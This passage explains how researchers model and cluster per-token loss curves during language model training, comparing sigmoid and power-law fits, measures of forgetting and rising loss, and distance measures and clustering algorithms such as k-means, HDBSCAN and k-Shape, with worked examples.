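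The pulses in the synthetic data are less uniform in shape. Wang and colleagues found the single shape that best accounts for all the aligned pulses, and it explained 86.3% of their energy (normally the sum of their squared values). That corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of about 0.93, close to the value for two pulses that differ twofold in sharpness. Adding a second shape raised the total to 94.8%. Each pulse was an average over tokens with similar learning times, so single tokens presumably vary more.

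Describing a curve by a single drop also loses some information. Chang and colleagues found that the curve for a given token can have similar peaks and dips in all five of their runs, which noise would not produce. The timing of the drop is probably the most informative single number for many tokens, but the evidence doesn't justify discarding the rest of the curve.

A better test would compute the change in raw loss between neighbouring checkpoints, align the curves by learning time and measure how much individual tokens differ from the average. However, aligning thousands of curves that contain only noise will still produce an average with a neat drop in the middle, because the fit centres on the largest fall in each curve. To reduce this effect, one can estimate the learning times from the odd-numbered checkpoints and compute the average from the even-numbered ones. Learning times from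 a second run would be safer, because slow fluctuations affect neighbouring checkpoints alike.

### Sigmoids or power laws

Many tokens may not have a distinct drop. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines OLMo 2 models trained on different amounts of text. It finds no obvious form that all the single-token curves share, but power laws fit a substantial fraction of them well. The loss follows a smooth power law only when averaged over enough tokens.

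A power law for a single token has the form

loss at step *t* = *b* + *c* × *t*^(−*α*)

where *b* is the loss it approaches, *c* sets the scale and *α* sets how fast it falls. The loss falls fastest at the beginning and slows down continually. There is no plateau before the fall, and no step at which the fall is centred. A token with such a curve has no learning time, although a fitting routine will still return a value for *τ*.

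The average follows a power law in both studies, so it can't settle the matter. Nor can a good fit, because noise hides the difference between a power law and a gentle sigmoid. The two studies also measured somewhat different things. Wang and colleagues followed one long run with a constant learning rate after warm-up, while the OLMo 2 curves combine checkpoints with separate runs of different lengths.

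*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect loss curves to have slow tails. Language models use the softmax function to turn raw scores for each vocabulary item into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model has to score that token far above the others. As the prediction improves, the gradient shrinks, so further improvement slows.

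Liu and colleagues' simplified model has a single layer of weights and learns to reproduce the output of a fixed network that makes confident predictions. When the scale of the model's scores, *β*, is large but still far below its target, the excess loss (the average loss above its minimum) is proportional to 1/*β*, and *β* grows at a rate proportional to 1/*β*². Therefore *β*³ grows in proportion to training time *t*, so *β* is proportional to *t*^(1/3) and the excess loss to *t*^(−1/3). Halving the excess loss takes eight times as much training. In simulations they measured an exponent of 0.34, and they found the same scaling in the average loss of the Pythia models.

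This result is for an average over many inputs, so it doesn't show that single tokens follow power laws. The same assumptions imply a different curve for a single input with one clearly best answer. If only one other answer competes with it, the loss on that input is ln(1 + e^(−*βm*)), where *m* is the lead of the correct answer at *β* = 1. If this loss is 0.1, it falls to about 0.01 after eight times as much training, which doubles *β*. The average over all inputs only halves, because it includes inputs on which two answers are almost tied.

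In this simplified model, the loss on a single token would therefore have a slow tail that neither follows a power law nor levels off rapidly like a sigmoid. Liu and colleagues also started some simulations from large weights that pointed in the wrong direction, and the loss could then drop sharply before settling into the slow decline. This suggests that the loss on real tokens might drop sharply and then have a long tail, which would explain why each form fits some of them.

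The choice of time axis matters here too. If one fits a sigmoid to the logarithm of the step, the part of the drop still to come is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*τ*)^*κ*)

where *κ* is the sharpness on the logarithmic axis. Long after the learning time, this is almost exactly the power law (*t*/*τ*)^(−*κ*). With *κ* = 1, 9% of the drop is still to come at ten times the learning time. This curve has a plateau at the start and a slow tail at the end, with the same number of parameters as the ordinary sigmoid. Any comparison between sigmoids and power laws should include it.

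The most direct test would be to fit all three forms to the same raw curves, leaving out the last fifth of training, and compare their predictions for that fifth. A sigmoid whose drop is over predicts a flat line, while the other two predict a further decline. Testing on withheld checkpoints also prevents the four-parameter forms from appearing to fit better than the three-parameter power law merely because they are more flexible. Using several runs would help, but it is better to fit each run separately and average the prediction errors than to average the curves. Averaging the curves from five runs cuts independent noise by more than half, but it turns sharp drops into a slope if a token's loss drops at different times in different runs.

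A quicker check is to fit the sigmoid twice, once to the whole curve and once to the first half of training. If the token has a real drop in the first half, the fitted learning time should barely change. A power law has no characteristic time, so its fitted learning time depends on the range of steps used in the fit. For a pure power law, a fit to steps 10,000 to 1,000,000 gives a learning time ten times as late as a fit to steps 1,000 to 100,000, if the checkpoints have the same relative spacing. Clusters based on such values would reflect the length of the run, so tokens that fail this check need to be compared by their whole curves instead.

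## Describing rises and forgetting

The sigmoids that Wang and colleagues fit can't describe a token whose loss falls to 4 bits, climbs to 8 and then falls again, because a sigmoid moves in only one direction. Some real curves do this, so a description of a loss curve also needs a measure of how much it rises.

### Forgettability

Chang and colleagues call their measure forgettability. They smooth a token's surprisal curve, find each peak and the low point before it, and add up the climbs:

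forgettability = sum over all rises of (surprisal at the peak − surprisal at the low point before it)

The table applies this to four hypothetical tokens, using lightly smoothed losses in bits.

| Training step | Recovered rise | Lasting rise | Late oscillation | No movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
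| 50,000 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| 300,000 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| 700,000 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 15.1 |
| 800,000 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| 900,000 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| **Forgettability** | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| **Final loss minus lowest loss** | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Spread in the last quarter** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

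For the token with the recovered rise, loss rises once, from 4.0 to 7.5 bits, so it scores 3.5. For the oscillating token, loss rises twice by 1.5 bits each time, so it scores 3.0. Forgettability separates the token whose loss stays flat from the other three, but it barely distinguishes those three from each other, even though their curves have little in common. Only one of the three shows a lasting rise, which is what forgetting usually means.

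Two more numbers distinguish them. The first is the final loss (the average over the last quarter of training) minus the lowest loss, which is large only for the lasting rise. The second is the standard deviation of the loss over the last quarter, which is large only for the oscillation. Chang and colleagues also record this standard deviation, as a measure of a token's variability.

Forgettability depends heavily on smoothing, because it adds up every rise in the curve and never subtracts the falls. Without smoothing, a flat curve with independent noise of 0.2 bits at each of 222 checkpoints would score about 25 bits. But the GAM that Chang and colleagues use smooths too much late in training. If its 25 segments are equally long on the logarithmic time axis, the last one runs from about step 680,000 to the end and would flatten most of the oscillation in the table. Chang and colleagues compute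 variability from the unsmoothed surprisals, so that measure can still reflect these swings, although their schedule has only about 11 checkpoints in the last quarter of training.

Across Chang and colleagues' million tokens, forgettability and final surprisal have a correlation of 0.622. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, since a lasting rise increases both. But they also found 269 tokens in the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final surprisal. Of these, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits that the model later recovered from.

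That 92% is partly expected, because a token's surprisal must have risen for its forgettability to be high, and must have come back down for its final surprisal to be low. The figure mainly shows that the forgettability score usually includes at least one large, sudden rise, not just many small ones. Such extreme cases are also rare. If the two measures were unrelated, about 2,500 tokens would meet both conditions.

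Another 32 tokens had very low forgettability and very high final surprisal. For 78% of them, surprisal never moved more than 20% from its starting value. The model never learned these tokens, so a clustering algorithm should not group them with tokens that the model learned and then forgot.

Forgetting can also mean that a model loses its memory of a passage it trained on. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the loss on a training batch fell after the model saw it, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then drifted back to the level of a model that had never seen the batch. This kind of forgetting can't explain rises in loss on tokens from text the model never trained on, which is another reason to use such text.

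### Rises that larger models recover from

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) had already found rising tokens in models of very different sizes. They examined OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, following 102,350 tokens from books. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity, which is the exponential of its loss, and classed the token as forgotten if the line had a statistically significant upward slope.

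Xia and colleagues then took the tokens whose loss rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first 10% of training and measured their loss in larger models, where it first rose and then fell. A lasting rise may therefore be specific to a model of that size or a run of that length. But some of the contrast probably comes from selection. They chose the tokens because their loss rose in the smaller model, and part of that rise will be noise that the larger models don't share.

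A straight-line fit can also miss a rise in a token's loss if the loss later returns to where it started, because the slope can then be close to zero. About 40% of tokens fell into none of the study's three classes (rising, falling and stagnant).

Xia and colleagues compared the parts of speech and text positions of the rising tokens and found no obvious pattern. This is likely because these properties describe the correct token, while a rise also depends on which other token has gained probability.

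### Why loss can rise while the model improves

A model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so it can't raise one without lowering others. When it learns a better rule, it lowers the probability of the tokens that a cruder rule happened to favour.

Early in training, the cruder rules are n-gram statistics. The model's predictions first resemble the frequencies of single tokens, then the frequencies of tokens given the previous token, and then statistics over longer sequences. For example, a text might begin "The powers that be refused". The table shows invented probabilities for two tokens that could follow "The powers that", and the loss for each if it came next.

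| Prediction based on | Probability of "be" | Loss on "be" | Probability of "the" | Loss on "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | 0.005 | 7.6 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| Previous token ("that") | 0.0005 | 11.0 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| Previous two tokens ("powers that") | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 3.6 |
| Previous three tokens ("The powers that") | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 4.6 |

The word "be" is common in English but rare directly after "that", so its loss rises by 3.4 bits when the model starts to use the previous token. The loss falls sharply once the model takes "powers" into account. This is a recovered rise, and nothing went wrong at any stage.

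In a different text, the same opening might continue "The powers that the treaty grants". The loss on "the" falls to 2.6 bits and then rises to 4.6, because the model now gives the idiom more probability. If the last row gives the true proportions and all the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, the average loss after this opening falls by about 6.8 bits between the second row and the last, even though the loss on "the" rises by 2. Chang and colleagues similarly caution about their own use of the word "forgetting". A rise means that the correct token has become less likely, but the model's probabilities may still match real text better overall.

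There is good evidence that models go through these stages. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens that Chang and colleagues' models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models also matched single-token frequencies most closely around then. Later they most closely matched the statistics of two-token sequences, then those of three, four and five tokens.

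Michaelov and colleagues found the same succession in transformers, Mamba and RWKV. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

These correlations are averages over many tokens, and they don't show that the succession caused any particular rise. An experiment in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing this. It measured the loss of the Pythia models on artificial text, some generated from single-token frequencies and some from two-token frequencies. Such text contains no patterns longer than two tokens, so a model that relies on longer patterns will do worse on it. The loss fell early in training and then rose, as one would expect if the models stopped relying on the simple statistics.

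Later in training, the loss fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, in which the models used the preceding text to adapt to its unusual statistics. If so, a rise in loss that later reverses can be a sign that the model has changed how it makes predictions, even when the loss only returns to its earlier level.

Xia and colleagues saw a similar reversal with more natural text. They generated passages by choosing tokens to which a 125-million-parameter model assigned higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were mostly grammatical but implausible, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". A 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on these passages fell and then rose during training, while the smallest model's kept falling. The 1.3-billion-parameter model apparently learned to predict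 fluent English and later learned that these passages, though fluent, are unlikely.

A researcher can check this explanation for a single token by computing its n-gram probabilities from the training text. If the token's probability given the previous token is lower than its overall frequency, its loss should rise soon after the point in training when the model's predictions best match single-token frequencies. The model's most likely token should change at the same time to one that often follows the previous token, which the researcher can check if they saved the most likely token at each checkpoint.

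### Conflict between examples

The loss on a token can also rise because a weight change that helps other tokens harms it. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, call the extreme form of this zero-sum learning, in which the model can't improve on some tokens without getting worse on others. They measure it by comparing the net change in loss with the total movement:

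*D* = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the absolute changes

Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −3, −1, +2 and +1 bits. The changes add up to −1, but the total movement is 7, so *D* = 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. If all four losses had fallen, *D* would be 0. When the average loss is falling, rises make up *D*/2 of the total movement, which is 43% here.

Mircea and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that the average loss abruptly starts to improve more slowly, between about steps 4,600 and 6,000. To see why, they split the change in average loss into two factors:

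|change in average loss| = *M* × (1 − *D*)

*M* is the average size of the change in a token's loss, whether up or down, between one step and the step twice as late. *D* is the fraction of this movement that cancels out across tokens. During the slowdown, *M* fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduces progress by a factor of 1.5, and *D* rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which reduces it by a factor of 10. The losses on individual tokens were still moving two-thirds as much as before, but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out. At *D* = 0.95, rises make up 47.5% of all movement, so rising losses are a normal part of training after the slowdown, although larger models have somewhat less cancellation.

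However, noise alone could produce the same value. If every loss improved by 0.025 and also changed at random with a standard deviation of 0.6, *D* would be about 0.95 and *M* about 0.48, without any conflict between particular tokens. Mircea and colleagues also found that the gradients for different tokens, the directions in which the weights would have to move to reduce each loss, became more opposed at about the same time as the slowdown. This supports real conflict at each step, but it doesn't show that the same tokens stay in conflict for thousands of steps, as clustering requires.

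In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) identified groups of examples that conflict repeatedly. They tracked the loss on every training example and inspected those with the largest rises and falls at a given step. Many belonged to pairs of groups that share a prominent feature but require opposite predictions from it.

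Training GPT-2 on web text revealed pairs of text groups whose losses move in opposite directions. In one pair, both groups contain a colon, but one continues with a new line and the other with "the". If the model bases its prediction on little more than the colon, a weight change that makes a new line more likely lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second. The next change may overshoot in the other direction, reversing the pattern. These swings can fade once the model learns to use the wider context to tell the groups apart. Another pair consists of quotations with the closing quotation mark before the full stop and quotations with it after.

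Most of Rosenfeld and Risteski's evidence comes from image classifiers, many of which they trained on the full dataset at every step. With small random batches, as in language model training, the paired losses still oscillated but did not always move in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues' results loosely fit the punctuation examples. They found that punctuation reaches low surprisal early but has high variability and forgettability.

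These swings can reverse within a few steps, but saved checkpoints are often hundreds or thousands of steps apart, so each recorded curve would look noisy and show no rhythm. Still, when one group's loss is above its usual level at a checkpoint, the opposing group's loss should tend to be below its own. One can look for such pairs by subtracting each token's smoothed curve from its raw losses and correlating the residuals. Repeating this in a second run helps rule out chance, because the colon texts should oppose each other in both runs even if the swings come at different times.

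Conflict between examples and the succession of n-gram stages partly overlap as causes of rising loss. When the model learns the idiom "the powers that be", its predictions improve on text containing the idiom but get worse on other text with the same opening. An n-gram stage is temporary and usually leaves a single rise, whereas an unresolved conflict can make the loss rise and fall many times.

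### Switching between behaviours late in training

Wen and colleagues found that a model they tested solved 81% of simple sums at one checkpoint and none at the next, and they found similar reversals in many other tasks. They tested OLMo 3 and Apertus with prompts in which a superficial pattern suggests one answer and the task requires another. In the sums, the model could continue the sequence of example answers or do the arithmetic. In another test, they labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", and checked whether the model followed the examples or the usual meaning of the words.

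The models kept switching between the two behaviours even after trillions of tokens, while their results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. In one test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model received about 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure. From 2 trillion tokens onward, it named the person correctly about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming the person's doctor, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

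Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The switching remained when they replaced accuracy with the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't come from small changes around a cutoff. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the switching but did not remove it. They suggest that mechanisms compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one dominates. In a small follow-up, they continued training one checkpoint on text chosen to favour either arithmetic or pattern matching, and the model settled into the intended behaviour. This is decent evidence that the training text matters, but it doesn't directly test the idea of limited capacity.

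The study measures answers to specially designed prompts, not the loss on tokens in ordinary text. The probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one swings, so the loss on the correct answer probably does too. It is unknown whether many tokens in ordinary text behave this way. A researcher could find out by adding the answers to such prompts as extra rows in the loss matrix and checking whether the loss on any ordinary tokens rises and falls with theirs.

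A second run would also help to separate this switching from the rises that Chang and colleagues describe. Those rises can occur at similar steps in all five runs, even though the order of the training text differs. If the timing of a model's switches depends on the text in each stretch of training, a model trained on the text in a different order should switch at different times.

### What rising tokens can reveal

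Several mechanisms could make the loss on a token fall. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice, an induction head would predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". A model that had learned from other texts that "Dursley" often follows "Mrs" would make the same prediction. If "Dursley" does come next, either mechanism lowers its loss.

When the losses on a cluster of tokens rise together, the wrong tokens that gained probability can reveal which rule the model has started to apply. In Olsson and colleagues' *Harry Potter* passage, the loss on "Potter" rises because the new induction heads predict "Dursley". A model that relied on general name frequencies might predict "Smith" instead. If the wrong tokens are mostly copies from earlier in the passage, an induction head is a likely cause. If they are common continuations of the previous word, the model has more likely reached the next n-gram stage.

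Frequency and difficulty can explain why tokens improve together, but they don't as easily explain why the losses of a group of tokens suddenly rise at the same step. Frequency could still contribute indirectly, because tokens with low n-gram probabilities tend to have higher forgettability. Testing this would require comparing the rising tokens with others of similar n-gram probability whose losses didn't rise.

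Each falling cluster is therefore a reason to look for a rising one at the same checkpoints. Clustering by ordinary correlation would put the two far apart, even if one mechanism drives both. A researcher can test the link by disabling the suspected mechanism, which should raise the loss on the tokens that had improved and lower it on the tokens that had got worse. The drop in loss would be the more convincing result, because almost any damage to a network can raise losses.

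## Choosing a distance and a clustering algorithm

To group loss curves, a researcher has to choose a distance measure, which defines how similar two curves are, and a clustering algorithm, which uses those distances to form groups. The distance measure often matters more. It alone can determine whether the same curves are grouped by when their loss drops or by how far it drops.

### Sorting by fixed rules

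Defining the groups in advance avoids having to choose a distance or a clustering algorithm. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) sorted tokens into four classes, named for whether the loss starts and ends high or low. They trained TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion more tokens of mathematical web text and recorded the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens after every billion training tokens.

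| Class | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High to low | 26% |
| Low to high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

The class names are a little misleading, because the rule depends mainly on how far the loss moves. Lin and colleagues fitted a straight line to each curve. If the line fell by more than 0.2 over the run, they classed the token as "high to low", and if it rose by more than 0.2, as "low to high". They split the remaining tokens by whether the final loss was above or below the average. A token whose loss falls steadily from 9.0 to 8.7 therefore counts as "high to low", although the model still can't predict it.

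Noise may explain the rise for some of the 12% of tokens with rising loss. Suppose a token's loss is constant apart from independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 at each of 16 checkpoints. The fitted line will then move by more than 0.2 about a third of the time, and half of those moves will be upward. Noise this large is implausible for tokens with a loss near zero but quite possible for harder ones.

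Like Xia and colleagues' straight-line fits, the rule hides movement that has no overall direction. Lin and colleagues found that the loss of many tokens in the two flat classes kept swinging widely. Most of those they looked at came from messy text such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographies, but some were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks.

For clustering by curve shape, the most important information that fixed rules discard is when the loss drops. A token whose loss drops in the first billion training tokens and one whose loss drops in the last billion can both be "high to low". This didn't matter much to Lin and colleagues, who wanted to pick out useful tokens to train on. Because the classes mean the same thing in every run, fixed rules are still a good way to set aside flat curves before clustering the rest.

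### Four tokens, grouped in different ways

The table shows the losses of four hypothetical tokens, in bits, at six checkpoints.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The loss drops early for A and B and late for C and D. It drops by 6 bits for A and C and by 3 bits for B and D. Lin and colleagues' rule would put all four in one class. The number the rule is based on, the fall in the fitted line, doesn't reflect timing here either. It is 6.9 bits for both A and C and 3.4 bits for both B and D.

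The usual starting point is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two curves. A and B differ by 3 bits at two checkpoints, so their distance is √(9 + 9) = 4.24. B and D also differ by 3 bits at two checkpoints, so B is equally far from the token that shares its timing and the token that shares its size.

| Pair | What they share | Raw losses | Standardised losses | Dynamic time warping | Changes in loss |
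|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Timing | 4.24 | 0 | 4.24 | 3.00 |
| C, D | Timing | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| A, C | Size | 8.49 | 2.45 | 0 | 8.49 |
| B, D | Size | 4.24 | 2.45 | 0 | 4.24 |
| A, D | Neither | 6.00 | 2.45 | 6.00 | 6.71 |
| B, C | Neither | 9.49 | 2.45 | 6.00 | 6.71 |

Standardising each curve, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, breaks the tie. A and B both become 1.41, 1.41, −0.71, −0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and C and D also become identical to each other, so the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}. Clustering standardised curves by Euclidean distance is equivalent to clustering by correlation, because the squared distance between two standardised curves with *n* checkpoints and correlation *r* is 2*n*(1 − *r*).

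Dynamic time warping produces the opposite grouping. It can match a checkpoint on one curve with an earlier or later checkpoint on the other, as long as the matches stay in order, and it finds the matching with the smallest total difference. For A and C, it matches A's two 8s with C's four 8s and A's four 2s with C's two 2s. Every matched pair is equal, so the distance is zero. On raw losses it therefore gives {A, C} and {B, D} and discards all information about timing.

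This is useful when differences in timing get in the way of the comparison. *Lead-Lag Relationships in Financial Markets* (2026) applies dynamic time warping to price series in which one asset may follow another with a delay. With loss curves, though, simultaneous drops are the main reason for suspecting a shared mechanism, so ignoring timing discards that evidence. Limiting how many checkpoints apart matched points can be preserves some of the timing information. The distance between A and C is 6.0 with a limit of one checkpoint and falls to zero with a limit of two. A narrow limit could be worthwhile if noise shifts the recorded drops by a checkpoint or so.

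The same data can have more than one sensible grouping. *On time series clustering with k-means* (Holder, Bagnall and Lines, 2024) gives a real example from recordings of a man and a woman pointing either a gun or a finger. A method could group the recordings by action or by actor. If the official labels are the actions, a perfect grouping by actor scores only 50%.

### Flat curves and noise

A serious drawback of standardising is that it can lead a clustering algorithm to group tokens the model never learns with tokens it learns early. Suppose we add a fifth token, E, which the model never learns and whose losses are 8.1, 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 7.9 and 8.0. On raw losses, E is more than 8 bits from every other token. But the standard deviation of E's losses is only 0.08 bits, so dividing by it magnifies their small fluctuations about 35 times as much as A's drop. E ends up 1.27 from A and B and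 2.61 from C and D, so a clustering algorithm would put it with the tokens learned early.

*Evaluation of k-means time series clustering based on z-normalization and NP-Free* (2024) warns of the same problem with flat series in general. With 222 checkpoints, random noise is much less likely to resemble a drop. Slow drift is more of a worry. For example, if the loss on many unlearned tokens fell by 0.1 bits as the learning rate declined, those tokens would look like a large cluster with a clear shared drop after standardising.

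Requiring a minimum change in loss, as for age of acquisition, largely solves this. Tokens whose smoothed loss never moves by more than, say, two bits are set aside, and only the rest are standardised.

One can also subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the size of the drop. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) tries both versions on each dataset and keeps whichever performs better on validation data. That requires known answers, which loss curves don't have. For the four tokens, subtracting the mean leaves B equally far from A and D (3.46 each). It helps more with tokens with the same drop but different final losses, such as one that falls from 8 bits to 2 and one that falls from 11 to 5.

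When the goal is to find mechanisms, removing flat curves and then fully standardising the rest is probably the better default. A new mechanism may reduce the loss by 1 bit on some tokens and 6 on others, depending on how well the model could already predict them, so there's no strong reason to separate tokens by how much their loss drops.

### Losses, changes in loss or fitted numbers

Kangaslahti and colleagues list three quantities one could use to cluster tokens: the loss at each checkpoint, the change in loss since the previous checkpoint, and the absolute value of that change.

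Changes in loss group the tokens by timing without any standardising. In the last column of the table, B's change is closer to A's (3.00) than to D's (4.24). But if two drops don't overlap, the distance is the same whether the drops are two checkpoints apart or two hundred.

Changes are also much noisier. Suppose the losses of two tokens each drop by 6 bits over ten checkpoints, one 50 checkpoints after the other, and independent noise of 0.2 bits affects all 222 checkpoints. On raw losses, the drops put the tokens about 42 bits apart, while noise alone would put two otherwise identical tokens about 4 bits apart. On changes, the drops contribute only 2.7 bits and the noise 5.9 bits. Anyone clustering changes should therefore smooth the curves first.

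In practice, it may not matter much whether tokens are clustered by their losses or by the changes in their losses. Kangaslahti and colleagues tried both on addition problems, looking for a cluster of digits that require carrying a 1. Such digits made up 51% of the best cluster using losses and 52% of the best cluster using changes.

A distance that ignores the direction of change groups tokens whose loss rises with tokens whose loss falls at the same time. This would be a poor choice for a first analysis, but it could help later to find a rising cluster that matches a falling one.

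The spacing of checkpoints also affects the distance. With Pythia's 1,000-step gaps, two curves with equal drops at steps 2,000 and 4,000 differ in only two columns, while two with drops at steps 100,000 and 110,000 differ in ten and so appear more than twice as far apart. Yet the later token took twice as long to learn in the first pair and only 10% longer in the second. Weighting each column by the gap it covers on a logarithmic time axis makes the distance reflect relative timing instead.

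The remaining option is to cluster the fitted numbers, such as learning time, drop size, final loss and sharpness. *Rock the KASBA* (2024) calls this general approach feature-based clustering, in which each series becomes a row in a table. This approach removes most of the noise and makes explicit which properties the clustering uses. However, the researcher has to put the numbers on comparable scales. If learning time is in steps and drop size in bits, a difference of 500 steps will outweigh any difference in drop size. Taking the logarithm of learning time and dividing each column by its standard deviation prevents this, but giving the columns equal weight is still a choice.

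Fitted numbers are also wrong wherever the fit is wrong, as with the misplaced learning times of tokens whose loss drops twice. Clustering the fitted numbers is reasonable for tokens that a single S-curve describes well. For other tokens, the clustering has to use the whole curve or additional numbers that describe the rises in loss.

### k-means

The k-means algorithm is the most common choice for forming groups. The researcher sets the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm then works as follows:

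1. Pick *k* curves as the initial centres.
2. Assign every curve to the nearest centre.
3. Replace each centre with the average of the curves assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Each round lowers the total squared distance between the curves and their centres, or leaves it unchanged. But the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose *k* is 2, the curves are the raw losses of A to D, and the initial centres are A and C. B joins A, while D is exactly 6.0 from both centres. If D joins C, the algorithm ends with the clusters {A, B} and {C, D} and a total squared distance of 27. If D joins A, it ends with {A, B, D} and {C} and a total of 24.

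The standard remedy is to run the algorithm several times from random starting points and keep the result with the lowest total. Holder and colleagues found that ten restarts made the results much more consistent across 112 datasets. But restarts can't correct a poor choice of distance, because the distance determines which clustering has the lowest total. In the example, restarts would favour {A, B, D} and {C}, which match neither timing nor size. On standardised losses, {A, B} and {C, D} have a total of zero.

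The main advantage of k-means is speed. It compares each curve only with the cluster centres, so it can handle a million tokens on an ordinary computer. It also returns an average curve for each cluster, which is easy to plot. Its main weakness is that it assigns every token to a cluster, however badly the token fits. Any noisy, flat curves that remain after standardising tend to collect in the cluster with the flattest average.

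### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering starts with every token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. This produces a tree, which the researcher cuts at some height to get the groups. With standardised losses, A merges with B and C with D at distance zero, and the two pairs merge at 2.45. The large gap between these distances suggests cutting the tree into two groups.

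The researcher can choose the number of clusters after seeing the tree, and the tree shows whether one group is inside another. For example, a large group of tokens that depend on the previous word might contain a smaller group that depends on a particular grammatical construction.

Ordinary hierarchical clustering needs the distance between every pair of tokens. For a million tokens, that is about 500 billion distances, or 2 terabytes at four bytes each. A sample of 20,000 tokens needs only 0.8 GB, so an alternative is to build the tree from a sample and then assign each remaining token to the nearest group. But the sample may contain too few examples of a rare mechanism.

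### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for regions where curves lie close together, separated by regions where they are sparse. It leaves tokens outside the dense regions unassigned, as outliers. Roughly, it works like this:

1. For each token, find the distance to its *m*-th nearest neighbour. A small distance means that the token is in a dense region.
2. Increase the distance between two tokens if either is in a sparse region, so that a few stray tokens can't form a bridge between two groups.
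3. Link all the tokens by the shortest available connections, then cut the connections from longest to shortest. The tokens gradually split into groups.
4. Ignore any fragment below a minimum size, and keep the groups that survive over the widest range of cuts.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose HDBSCAN because it identifies outliers and can find both tight and loose clusters in the same data. Identifying outliers is useful for loss curves because many tokens don't depend on any single mechanism and don't clearly belong to a cluster. HDBSCAN also doesn't require the researcher to set the number of clusters.

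Its settings still matter a lot. Kangaslahti and colleagues required at least 150 tokens per cluster for addition and 300 for Wikipedia text, and set *m* to one fifteenth of the number of tokens. They tuned these values on the addition task, where they knew the correct groups, and used similar proportions for the Wikipedia text.

Copying this choice of *m*, which grows with the sample size, would be a mistake when searching for rare mechanisms. With 5,000 tokens, *m* is 333. The 333rd neighbour of a token in a tight group of 200 lies outside the group, so HDBSCAN will not treat the group as dense, even though it exceeds the minimum size. With a million tokens, *m* would be about 67,000, and HDBSCAN would miss a mechanism that affects one token in a thousand. A fixed *m* of 50 or 100 makes more sense in a large sample.

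Density is also hard to estimate from hundreds of noisy columns. Smoothing the curves and reducing each one to a few numbers should help. Those numbers can come from fitting a function to the curve or from principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the curves differ.

### k-Shape and related methods

k-Shape resembles k-means but uses a distance that ignores shifts in time. As *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) describes it, the method standardises both curves, slides one along the other and computes the correlation at every shift, filling the gap at the end with zeros. The distance is 1 minus the highest correlation, so it runs from 0 for identical shapes to 2 for opposite ones.

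Without a shift, the correlation between A and C is 0.5. Moving A two checkpoints later raises it to 0.67, so the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.33. A and B are still at distance zero, and k-Shape would still group the four tokens by timing. When applied to changes in loss, k-Shape discards much more of the timing information. Each drop becomes a short pulse, which a shift can line up almost perfectly, so the distance between A and C falls to 0.1 and all four tokens would look nearly the same.

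k-Shape could answer a different question, namely how many kinds of curve there are regardless of timing. It might separate single drops from double drops and recovered rises. It could also help to compare models that learn at different speeds.

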